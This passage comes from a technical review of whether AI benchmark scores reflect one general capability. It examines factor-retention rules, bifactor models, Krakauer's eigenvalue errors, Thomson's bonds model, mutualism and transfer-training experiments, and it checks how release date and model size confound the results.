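The number of components a study finds depends heavily on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is very lenient when there are almost as many tests as models. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1. If one general ability explained half the variance on every task in a table of the same size, and the rest was specific to single tasks, Kaiser's rule would still keep about eight components, one for the general ability and about seven produced by chance.

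Maimon and colleagues' data probably do contain more than one dimension. Their eight components reached 85% of the total variance, whereas the eight in this imaginary case would explain only about 70%. But Kaiser's rule is poor evidence that the number of dimensions is eight, and the 85% threshold is arbitrary. Parallel analysis would have been a better check on the number.

Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis disagree in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In an analysis of nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would keep two factors. But when the same scores were randomly reshuffled, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue, which is the usual cutoff, was 1.92, so parallel analysis keeps only one.

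The choice of tests matters at least as much. A factor needs several tests that share something, so an ability that only one benchmark measures will usually be counted as variation specific to that benchmark. Four of the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used measured next-word prediction in slightly different texts. Without those four, the analysis would have had little basis for a language-modeling factor. Burnell and colleagues warn that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it.

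The opposite happens when researchers choose benchmarks that resemble one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used ten benchmarks widely accepted as measures of AI intelligence, with scores for more than 100 models. All ten loadings were above 0.76. The paper treats this as both strong evidence of a general capability and a limitation of current testing, since so many benchmarks measure the same thing. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the second weakens the first, because finding one factor among ten similar tests reveals little about abilities that none of them measures.

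The way researchers present their results can also hide a general factor. Factor analysis doesn't determine a unique set of factors, because researchers can rotate the factors, like turning the axes of a graph, without changing how well they fit the data. Suppose two groups of tests all load at 0.7 on a general factor, and a second factor separates the groups, with loadings of 0.4 for one and −0.4 for the other. After a 45-degree rotation, each group loads at about 0.78 on its own factor and about 0.21 on the other group's factor. The predicted correlations are exactly the same, but the general factor is no longer visible.

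Maimon and colleagues used a rotation called varimax, which favors factors with a few high loadings and keeps them uncorrelated. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also means that the lack of a general factor in their results is not evidence against one. For this reason, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for the most advanced models, allows its factors to correlate. They were strongly correlated even after date adjustment, which removes the part of each score that a model's release date predicts.

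### Six structures compared on the same data

Researchers can propose several factor structures in advance and test which one fits, instead of counting factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* with more than 4,000 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using data up to March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover instruction-following, mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of multi-step reasoning. The team used the models' answers to individual questions, so they could separate what a benchmark's questions share with each other from what they share with the other benchmarks.

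The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyze at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted six structures to the sample, and repeated this 400 times. They also shuffled the questions between benchmarks and fitted the structures again. If a structure fits well because the benchmarks measure different abilities, it should fit much worse after the shuffling.

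The table below shows the CFI with true and with shuffled labels. The last column shows how well each structure predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, in data the team had held back. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
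| One general factor | 0.76 | not applicable | 0.90 |
| A general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus six uncorrelated specific ones | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model with correlated specific factors fits best but predicts much worse, which suggests that it is flexible enough to fit noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model, which is simpler and predicts best. A model with only unrelated abilities can't explain why the benchmarks correlate, and a model with only a general factor fits worse than any model that also has benchmark factors.

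Unrelated factors still predict answers as well as the plain bifactor model does. This can happen because a factor for mathematics alone also picks up whatever general ability contributes to mathematics. Good predictions within a benchmark are therefore weak evidence for or against a general factor.

When the labels are shuffled at random, the most flexible structure has a CFI of 0.87, which is better than the plain bifactor model achieves with the true labels. A structure can therefore fit well without describing real abilities. Hardy and colleagues say that larger sets of questions would probably favor the most complex structure even more, but that this would not make it more likely to be true. They also note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether they also do this with AI data.

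The reliability of the specific factors is more informative than their number. In the plain bifactor model, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 in held-out data. The specific factors for instruction-following and mathematics reached 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. So two of the six benchmarks measure something distinct from the general factor with moderate reliability, while the other four measure little else that could be detected with these samples of questions. The instruction-following factor also depended heavily on whether the developer had tuned the model to follow instructions, as one would expect of a real and trainable skill.

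### The argument that the general factor has weakened

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the number of dimensions is growing. He says models differed almost entirely in one general ability until early 2024 and have since become more specialized.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in late 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores exist, because companies stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This analysis produced the 90% figure for the first component.

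Newer models are better at nearly everything, so part of that 90% could reflect progress over time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzed what was left. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. With that trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. Parallel analysis again kept one factor.

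To look for change over time, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately. The analysis leaves out GPQA Diamond because too few of the early models had been tested on it. The last column gives figures corrected for an error of scale.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component, share of total variance | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
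|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Since September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer links the peak of 92% to a time when every company was taking the same approach, using larger models and more data. The figure fell as companies began to specialize, for example by building models that reason at length before answering. In the last period the second eigenvalue rises above 1, which Krakauer tentatively reads as a sign of a second dimension.

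### Checking the decline

The published figures for the last period can't all be right. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues must add up to 4. A first component that explains 64% of the variance has an eigenvalue of 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for all the others together. The second eigenvalue therefore can't be 1.88.

The likely cause is a common mismatch in statistical software, where one step divides by the number of models, n, and another by n − 1. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n / (n − 1), which is 4/3 for four models. Correcting for this gives 1.88 × 3/4 = 1.41, which fits. The same correction gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the paper's appendix. In the first period, the second eigenvalue drops from 1.24 to 0.83, so the early sign of a second factor disappears.

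The corrected value for the last period is still above 1, but that means very little. Four models allow only three components, whose eigenvalues must average 1.33, so random numbers would often produce a second eigenvalue above 1. The 64% is also close to what random numbers would give. Krakauer says that the second dimension separates MATH and GPQA from the other benchmarks, but GPQA is not among the four benchmarks in this analysis.

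The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on more data, and on all five benchmarks it is slightly larger, from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that it must be real because models within a period are only a few months apart, too little time for progress to matter. That is true of the later period, which lasted six months, but the earlier one lasted thirteen, and its models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A wider range of ability raises correlations, so the general factor could look weaker in the later period just because the models were closer in ability. Some benchmarks were also becoming too easy, and when most models score near the maximum, the small remaining differences are mostly noise.

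Krakauer's date-adjusted result supports the same conclusion. With the time trend removed, the first component explains 77% of the variance across all the models, including the earlier ones. If it had truly explained 92% among the earlier models and 77% among the later ones, we would expect the combined figure to fall between the two.

The samples are also too small to tell the two periods apart with confidence. For a single correlation of 0.73 among seven models, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.96, which includes the earlier period's average of 0.90. And when Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on four benchmarks fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

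Krakauer also reports a change in the general factor that the paper calls a "Great Rotation", but the change was very small. Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. The old and new weights have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical, and removing that model from the full sample has nearly as large an effect. Krakauer suggests that the factor changed because models now hand some of their work to tools. The scores can't show whether this is true, because these benchmarks were designed to test models without tools.

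### Trade-offs that the arithmetic creates

After subtracting the first component, the general factor, from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence that general ability hides competing specialties, so that "knowledge trades off against code" once the general factor is removed.

A short derivation, which is not in Krakauer's paper, shows that the average had to be close to −0.24 whatever the models were like. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. If the weights were exactly equal, subtracting the component would be the same as subtracting each model's average score. For example, a model with standardized scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6 has an average of 1.0, which leaves 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. These remainders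 add up to zero, as they would for any model, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others.

For K benchmarks, call the remainders e₁ to e_K. Because they add up to zero for every model, the variance of their sum is also zero. That variance consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice). If every remainder has the same variance, v, and the average covariance is c, then:

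Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −v / (K − 1)

Dividing the covariance by the variance v gives the correlation, so the average correlation must be −1/(K − 1). For five benchmarks (K = 5), that is −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two differ slightly because the weights and variances are not exactly equal. Models whose scores depended only on one general ability and random error would also produce this negative average, so it is not evidence that general ability suppresses special ones.

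This also weakens a second argument. Krakauer compared the remaining correlations among four benchmarks in the two middle periods. Four of the six pairs were negative both times, which Krakauer took as a sign of real trade-offs. But with four benchmarks, the average correlation has to be about −0.33, so most pairs will be negative in any period, and some will be negative in both periods by chance.

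The benchmark scores don't show the trade-off we would expect if models had to give up one ability to gain another. Even after date adjustment, models that did better than expected on any one of the five benchmarks tended to do better on all the others.

### Reasoning and execution

The arithmetic fixes only the average of the remaining correlations, so it can't explain why some pairs are far above −0.25 and others far below. After the general factor is removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Correlations between benchmarks from different pairs are strongly negative, at −0.80 for GSM8K with GPQA Diamond and −0.68 for HumanEval with GPQA Diamond. Krakauer calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning cluster, and GSM8K and HumanEval an execution cluster, meaning tasks that mostly require carrying out familiar steps correctly.

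The same clusters appear in the date-adjusted scores, where the general factor is still present and nothing forces the correlations to be negative. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47. This clustering is the strongest part of Krakauer's case. It suggests two group factors beneath a much larger general one, which is close to the structure Hardy and colleagues prefer.

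The evidence is still thin. It comes from 19 models, and with the general factor removed, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the period up to March 2024 but 0.13 in the following six months. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any of the seven analyses where Krakauer could apply it.

The clusters may also reflect difficulty more than kinds of thinking. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics but fall in different clusters. GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, is grouped with the short programming tasks of HumanEval, which many of these models also scored well on. MATH, which consists of competition problems, is grouped with graduate-level science. Maimon and colleagues also found that tasks of similar difficulty tended to group together across subjects. Krakauer's five benchmarks don't include a hard programming test, which would help settle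 the question. Such a test should group with HumanEval if the clusters reflect abilities and with MATH if they reflect difficulty.

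## The view that developers, not a single ability, produce the correlations

A model could do well on every benchmark because it has one powerful ability that all of them require, or because its developer worked on coding, mathematics and reading separately, with enough money and staff to improve all three. Either way, the scores would correlate and factor analysis would produce a large general factor, so we can't tell the cause from the factor's size.

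In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a contingent world, models have many unrelated abilities that each need separate work. These abilities rise together only because customers want models that can do many things. AI has had examples of both. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of text, mostly from the web, yet they beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

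Differences in developers' resources could produce correlations as high as the real ones, even without a general ability. Suppose each benchmark tests a separate skill, and a model's score depends on its developer's overall resources plus the priority the developer gave to that skill. Resources affect every score, and the priorities are unrelated to one another. This is the same equation as in the one-factor model, with resources in place of general ability. If resources account for 73% of the variance in scores on each benchmark, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

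### "Claudiness"

Burnham looked for signs of developers' choices in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using the best result for any model with several reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight, and then ran a principal component analysis.

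The first component explained about half of the variance, less than in the leaderboard studies, perhaps because these benchmarks are more varied. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the others looked like noise. It had positive weights on benchmarks where models work as agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the visual tests VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28) and on FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Burnham showed the list to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, as expected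 of a component unrelated to overall ability.

Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a deep world, they should have improved at both. Burnham counts this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, because the component is small and barely distinguishable from noise.

Estimating a missing score from similar models makes those models look more alike than they are. A parallel analysis accounts for this only if its random data have the same gaps, filled in the same way. The component could also reflect something other than Anthropic's priorities, just as the second component in the Harbor results reflected the choice of harness.

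Burnham sees better evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if improving a single ability made models better at everything. But the spending isn't conclusive either, since training on narrow data could produce broad improvements.

### Human g without a general ability

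Psychologists have argued for over a century about what causes g in humans. Spearman attributed it to a single cause, a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size instead. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that all of these matter for intelligence, but that psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the single cause.

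In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the correlations don't require a single cause. He imagined ten tests, each scored by adding up some of 145 dice. Of these dice, 109 counted toward only one test each, and the other 36 counted toward several, but never more than five. Thomson and some students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The correlations between the tests passed Spearman's own statistical check for a general factor, although no die counted toward all ten.

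If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them, their correlation is:

r = s / √(n₁ × n₂)

For example, two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 5 / √420, or 0.24. Thomson compared all these correlations with those a true general factor would produce, using 19 dice common to every test. The two sets differed by only 0.016 on average, so telling them apart would have taken more than a thousand test-takers.

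Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests share about 250 of their 500 elements, so they correlate at about 250 / 500 = 0.5. The overlap typically varies by only about eight elements, so most of the correlations fall between 0.48 and 0.52. Across ten tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements would be common to all of them, but a factor analysis would still find one dominant factor, with every test loading on it at about 0.71. To match the average correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks, each benchmark would have to draw on 73% of the elements.

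Thomson concluded only that the correlations couldn't establish whether general ability existed. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies on Spearman's behalf that an element that can help with any test is a small piece of general ability. This is a good objection, because in the example above, the sum of a person's 1,000 elements correlates at 0.71 with every test and so predicts scores exactly as g would. The two accounts differ about what happens when someone trains for one test. If training raises all 500 elements behind that test equally, another test gains half as much, because it uses about half of them. In Spearman's account, the other test gains only if the training raises g.

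Thomson's theory also fits some findings about people poorly. Van der Maas and colleagues report that repeating digits forward and repeating them backward correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share many elements, while some tasks that seem unrelated correlate strongly. They propose mutualism instead, in which abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake, where water quality, plants and animals might all do well together without any single "lake factor".

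With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, their equation for the growth of the first is:

growth of x₁ = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁M₁₂x₁x₂/K₁

Here a₁ sets the speed of growth, K₁ is the level the ability would reach alone, and M₁₂ is how much the other ability helps it. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M₁₂x₂. If a person's two abilities would reach 100 and 60 alone, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.25, they end up at about 123 and 91. If the K values are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 2M / (1 + M²), which is 0.47 when M is 0.25. Moderate mutual help is therefore enough to produce a correlation like those between human tests.

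Process overlap theory, proposed by Kovacs and Conway in 2016, updates Thomson's idea by specifying the processes. As Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, many test questions require both processes that control attention and more specialized ones, such as verbal or spatial processes. No single process is necessary for every question. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but it can't make up for poor attention. If someone has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attentional part, the chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

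When Kovacs and Conway simulated data from this theory, a model with a general factor fit the data, even though the simulation contained no general ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of several abilities rather than a measure of one underlying ability.

### Counterparts in AI

Each of these explanations has a plausible counterpart in AI, and they predict different results when a developer trains a model on only one skill.

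| Explanation | Possible counterpart in AI | Expected effect of training one skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | A shared architecture that turns more training into more of one ability | Everything improves, if the training raises that ability |
| Overlapping elements | Facts and methods learned from shared training text | Tasks that use the same elements improve |
| Mutualism | Skills that help each other during training | Related skills improve, especially if their training continues |
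| Process overlap | Following instructions or keeping track of long inputs | Tasks improve where that process was the weak point |
| Separate work by developers | Shared targets, such as popular benchmarks | Other skills stay the same |

Correlations come from differences between models, so something that all models share equally can't produce them. Nearly all large language models use a version of the same architecture, the transformer, so the architecture alone can't explain why one model beats another. It could explain why a model with more training improves at many tasks at once. Shared training text could likewise produce correlations only if models differed in how much they learned from it.

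Process overlap fits failures like Gemma-4's on the cybersecurity benchmarks, where a model knows the subject but gets the format of its answers wrong.

There is also evidence that shared targets affect scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. When they gave each model the same task-relevant training before testing it, most of the abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models no longer seemed to.

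### Ways to tell the explanations apart

Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual skill, using questions they could not have seen in training. A strong correlation with general capability would be evidence for the deep world, since developers would have had no reason to work on that skill. However, outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the best-known unusual benchmarks would give a biased picture, and when every model scores near zero, the scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

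A strong correlation between scores on unusual and ordinary tasks would count against purely separate abilities. But it wouldn't distinguish Thomson's account from Spearman's, because an unusual task could draw on many of the same elements as ordinary tasks.

Researchers can test this view more directly by training a model on one skill and measuring how its other skills change. Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards that make successful behavior more likely.

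### Training on mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 open reasoning models on tests of mathematics, science, planning, coding and following instructions. It reports that most models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. But developers had trained these models in different ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of learning mathematics.

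Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then tested them on 18 benchmarks. Qwen improved by an average of 12 percentage points on the four mathematics benchmarks. Of the other 14, eight improved and six got worse:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
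|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen's largest gain was outside mathematics, from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The low starting score suggests that Qwen had trouble with the answer format, so the gain probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. Without CoQA, the average gain outside mathematics was only half a point. That average combines clear gains in programming, science and planning with losses in using tools and following instructions.

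These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Qwen's abilities are entirely separate or the view that it has only one. If they were entirely separate, learning mathematics should not have helped with programming and planning. The same training also made Qwen worse at following instructions, which should not have happened if it had only one ability. Gemma's results make a simple explanation even harder, because its scores on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's after training on the same problems. Gemma also gained only about two points in mathematics, so there was less improvement to carry over to other tasks.

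Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles Thomson's. In their account, different tasks share a library of strategies, and training makes the model more likely to choose the ones that earned rewards. Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time on a new task, B 30% and C 20%. Training on mathematics favors A and B and eliminates C. The chance of choosing A becomes 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, and that of B becomes 37.5%. The model's success rate on the new task then rises from 50% to 62.5% if only A works, but falls from 20% to zero if only C works.

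Thomson's elements can all grow stronger together, but making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. The same training can therefore help some tasks and harm others.

The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Cheng and colleagues took 16 answers per question from Qwen both before and after training, and used another AI model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits their account. But 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier sample. Qwen may have rarely used these strategies before training, or it may have learned something new.

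### Training agents

Agents have shown less transfer than Qwen did. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in one of four simulated environments at a time and tested it in all four: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks). The table gives success rates in percent.

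| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in one environment raised success there by 36 points on average, but lowered it in every other environment, by about four points on average. Training on ALFWorld's household tasks caused the largest drop on SciWorld's laboratory tasks, even though both involve handling objects.

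The losses depended partly on how the model was trained. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the descriptions in WebShop, the trained model's success rate on ALFWorld was 25.8% instead of 17.0%, and 25.8% was higher than its rate before training. The model may originally have learned habits that worked only for WebShop's usual descriptions, so the original drop doesn't show that shopping and household tasks have nothing in common.

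Skills transfer more easily between tasks with the same structure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used six social environments, two of which, Craigslist and Marketplace, involved negotiating prices. Training on Craigslist raised Marketplace scores from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on Marketplace raised Craigslist scores from 0.318 to 0.502, but its average effect on all five other environments was about zero, so the remaining four must have lost a little on average. This pattern looks more like a group factor for negotiation than a general ability.

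Training transfers less well to problems that require new operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on basic skills for organizing data and then tested on harder problems that also required an unfamiliar step, such as dividing points along a chosen dimension. The basic training helped only a little. Gains were also modest when the tasks were phrased in realistic everyday language, although this changed the wording more than the underlying problem.

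### The case for a deeper common ability

Several results give more support to the view that a single general ability produces the correlations. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports training agents on tasks that combine several software environments. On outside benchmarks, the agents improved on average even on the tasks least similar to their training, and greater similarity didn't consistently bring larger gains. We would expect this if training had improved something general, but that could be a shared process, such as using tools correctly, rather than a single ability used in every task. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports smaller benefits from application-focused training, with scores rising from 25.8 to 28.0 in code editing and from 74.3 to 76.0 in following instructions.

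Cheng and colleagues also found that one skill can help another develop. Qwen scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 after they added 5,000 coding problems to its mathematics training, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Both training runs had the same number of steps, so extra practice in mathematics can't explain the difference. Mutualism predicts this kind of help, though this evidence is a single comparison.

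A defender of the deep world can also object that these experiments test the wrong stage of training. Language models acquire most of their broad abilities earlier, from huge amounts of text, and brief training on one kind of task may damage those abilities without showing that they were separate. The experiments also used fairly small models, whereas leading developers train much larger ones on many kinds of task at once. These are reasonable objections to drawing conclusions about the origin of the general factor, but the losses still count against the claim that anything that improves a model on one task improves it on all of them.

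The best reply to this view is an experiment that gave every model the same preparation. If developers create the correlations by preparing models for popular benchmarks, equal preparation should weaken them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on the same practice material for each benchmark. The average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks rank each pair of models. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it.

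So unequal preparation had been hiding agreement between benchmarks rather than creating it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates what models can achieve after equal preparation. Equal preparation also restored the link between benchmark scores and how well a model predicts ordinary text. The language-modeling factor that Burnell and colleagues found in early models may therefore have come partly from differences in training rather than from a separate ability.

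This is strong evidence against the idea that teaching to the test explains the general factor. It is much weaker evidence against the broader contingent view, because a little extra training for each benchmark doesn't remove the differences in model size or in the amount and quality of training text. A developer with more money can pay for larger models and for more and better text, so its models could still score higher on most benchmarks after all models had the same extra training.

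## How much of the general factor is release date and model size

Most factor analyses of AI include models of very different sizes and release dates. Combining weak and strong models raises the correlations between benchmarks, and the general factor might be little more than this effect. If so, the factor should mostly disappear among models of similar size and age.

### Two generations in one sample

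Suppose half the models in a sample are from an old generation and half are from a new one. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks are unrelated, so a model that beats its peers at mathematics is no more likely than any other to beat them at coding. Scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 1 within each generation, and the new generation's average is d higher on every benchmark.

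The two averages then lie d/2 above and below the overall average. This gap adds (d/2)², or d²/4, to the variance of each benchmark. It adds the same amount to the covariance of each pair, because it moves both benchmarks together. The differences within a generation add 1 to each variance and nothing to the covariances. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation in the combined sample:

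r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With a gap of two standard deviations, the correlation is 0.50, about the human average. With a gap of three, it is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and the first component of twelve benchmarks would explain 72% of the total variance. Factor analysis would produce a strong general factor even though benchmark scores are uncorrelated within each generation.

If the benchmarks also correlate at w within each generation, the numerator becomes w + d²/4. The table shows the combined correlation with and without a human-like correlation within each generation.

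| Gap between generations (d) | Combined correlation if w = 0 | Combined correlation if w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 is therefore ambiguous. A gap of two standard deviations would produce it if the benchmarks otherwise correlated like human tests, and so would a gap of about 3.3 if they were otherwise unrelated.

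The calculation also works backward. If release date explains a share s of the variance on every benchmark, the correlation that remains among models of the same date is:

w = (r − s) / (1 − s)

When r is 0.73 and date explains half of the variance, w is 0.46. This is only a rough guide because benchmarks don't all depend equally on date, but it is useful when a study reports r and s without w.

Real leaderboards contain groups like these. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford clustered 409 entries from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard by factor score. Two groups gave the best fit under each of three clustering methods. The weaker group had 302 entries with a median release date of September 2025, and the stronger had 107 with a median of March 2026. Clustering by score guarantees that the groups differ in score, but not that their median release dates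 differ by six months.

### The same problem with age in people

Psychologists have the same difficulty when they test people of different ages together, because average differences between the age groups make the tests correlate. Hofer calls this "mean-induced association" in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data* and recommends studying people in narrow age bands. Agelink van Rentergem, de Vent and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Functioning in Cognitively Healthy Participants* that a wide age range can make a single cognitive factor appear, on which older people do badly and younger people do well. They recommend testing people of similar age or including age in the analysis.

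Spearman corrected for age in 1904, according to *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work*, a summary of his original paper. Researchers also analyze children's intelligence tests one age group at a time, as in *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*.

Correcting for age and sex shrinks the human general factor but does not remove it. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that among volunteers between 44 and 81, the general factor accounted for 40% of the total variance before the correction and 32% afterward. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed people who were all born in 1936, so age differences could not contribute. The general factor accounted for 25% of the variance in their 13 tests at the first round of testing and 36% at the fifth. *Cognitive Function in Childhood and Lifetime Cognitive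 Change* describes three other British groups, each of a single age, in which the first component accounted for more of the variance, 46 to 52%. Those groups took only three or four tests, though, and with so few tests the first component would account for 25 to 33% even if the tests were unrelated.

Release date can matter far more for AI models than age did for the Biobank volunteers. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), also by Zhu, overall capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks to allow a factor analysis of the correlations that remained after removing the general trend.

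### Removing model size

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tested whether the general factor is really a measure of model size. The data covered 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns used 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard rather than whole benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard's multiple-choice problems include spotting sarcasm, reading tables and following objects as they change places.

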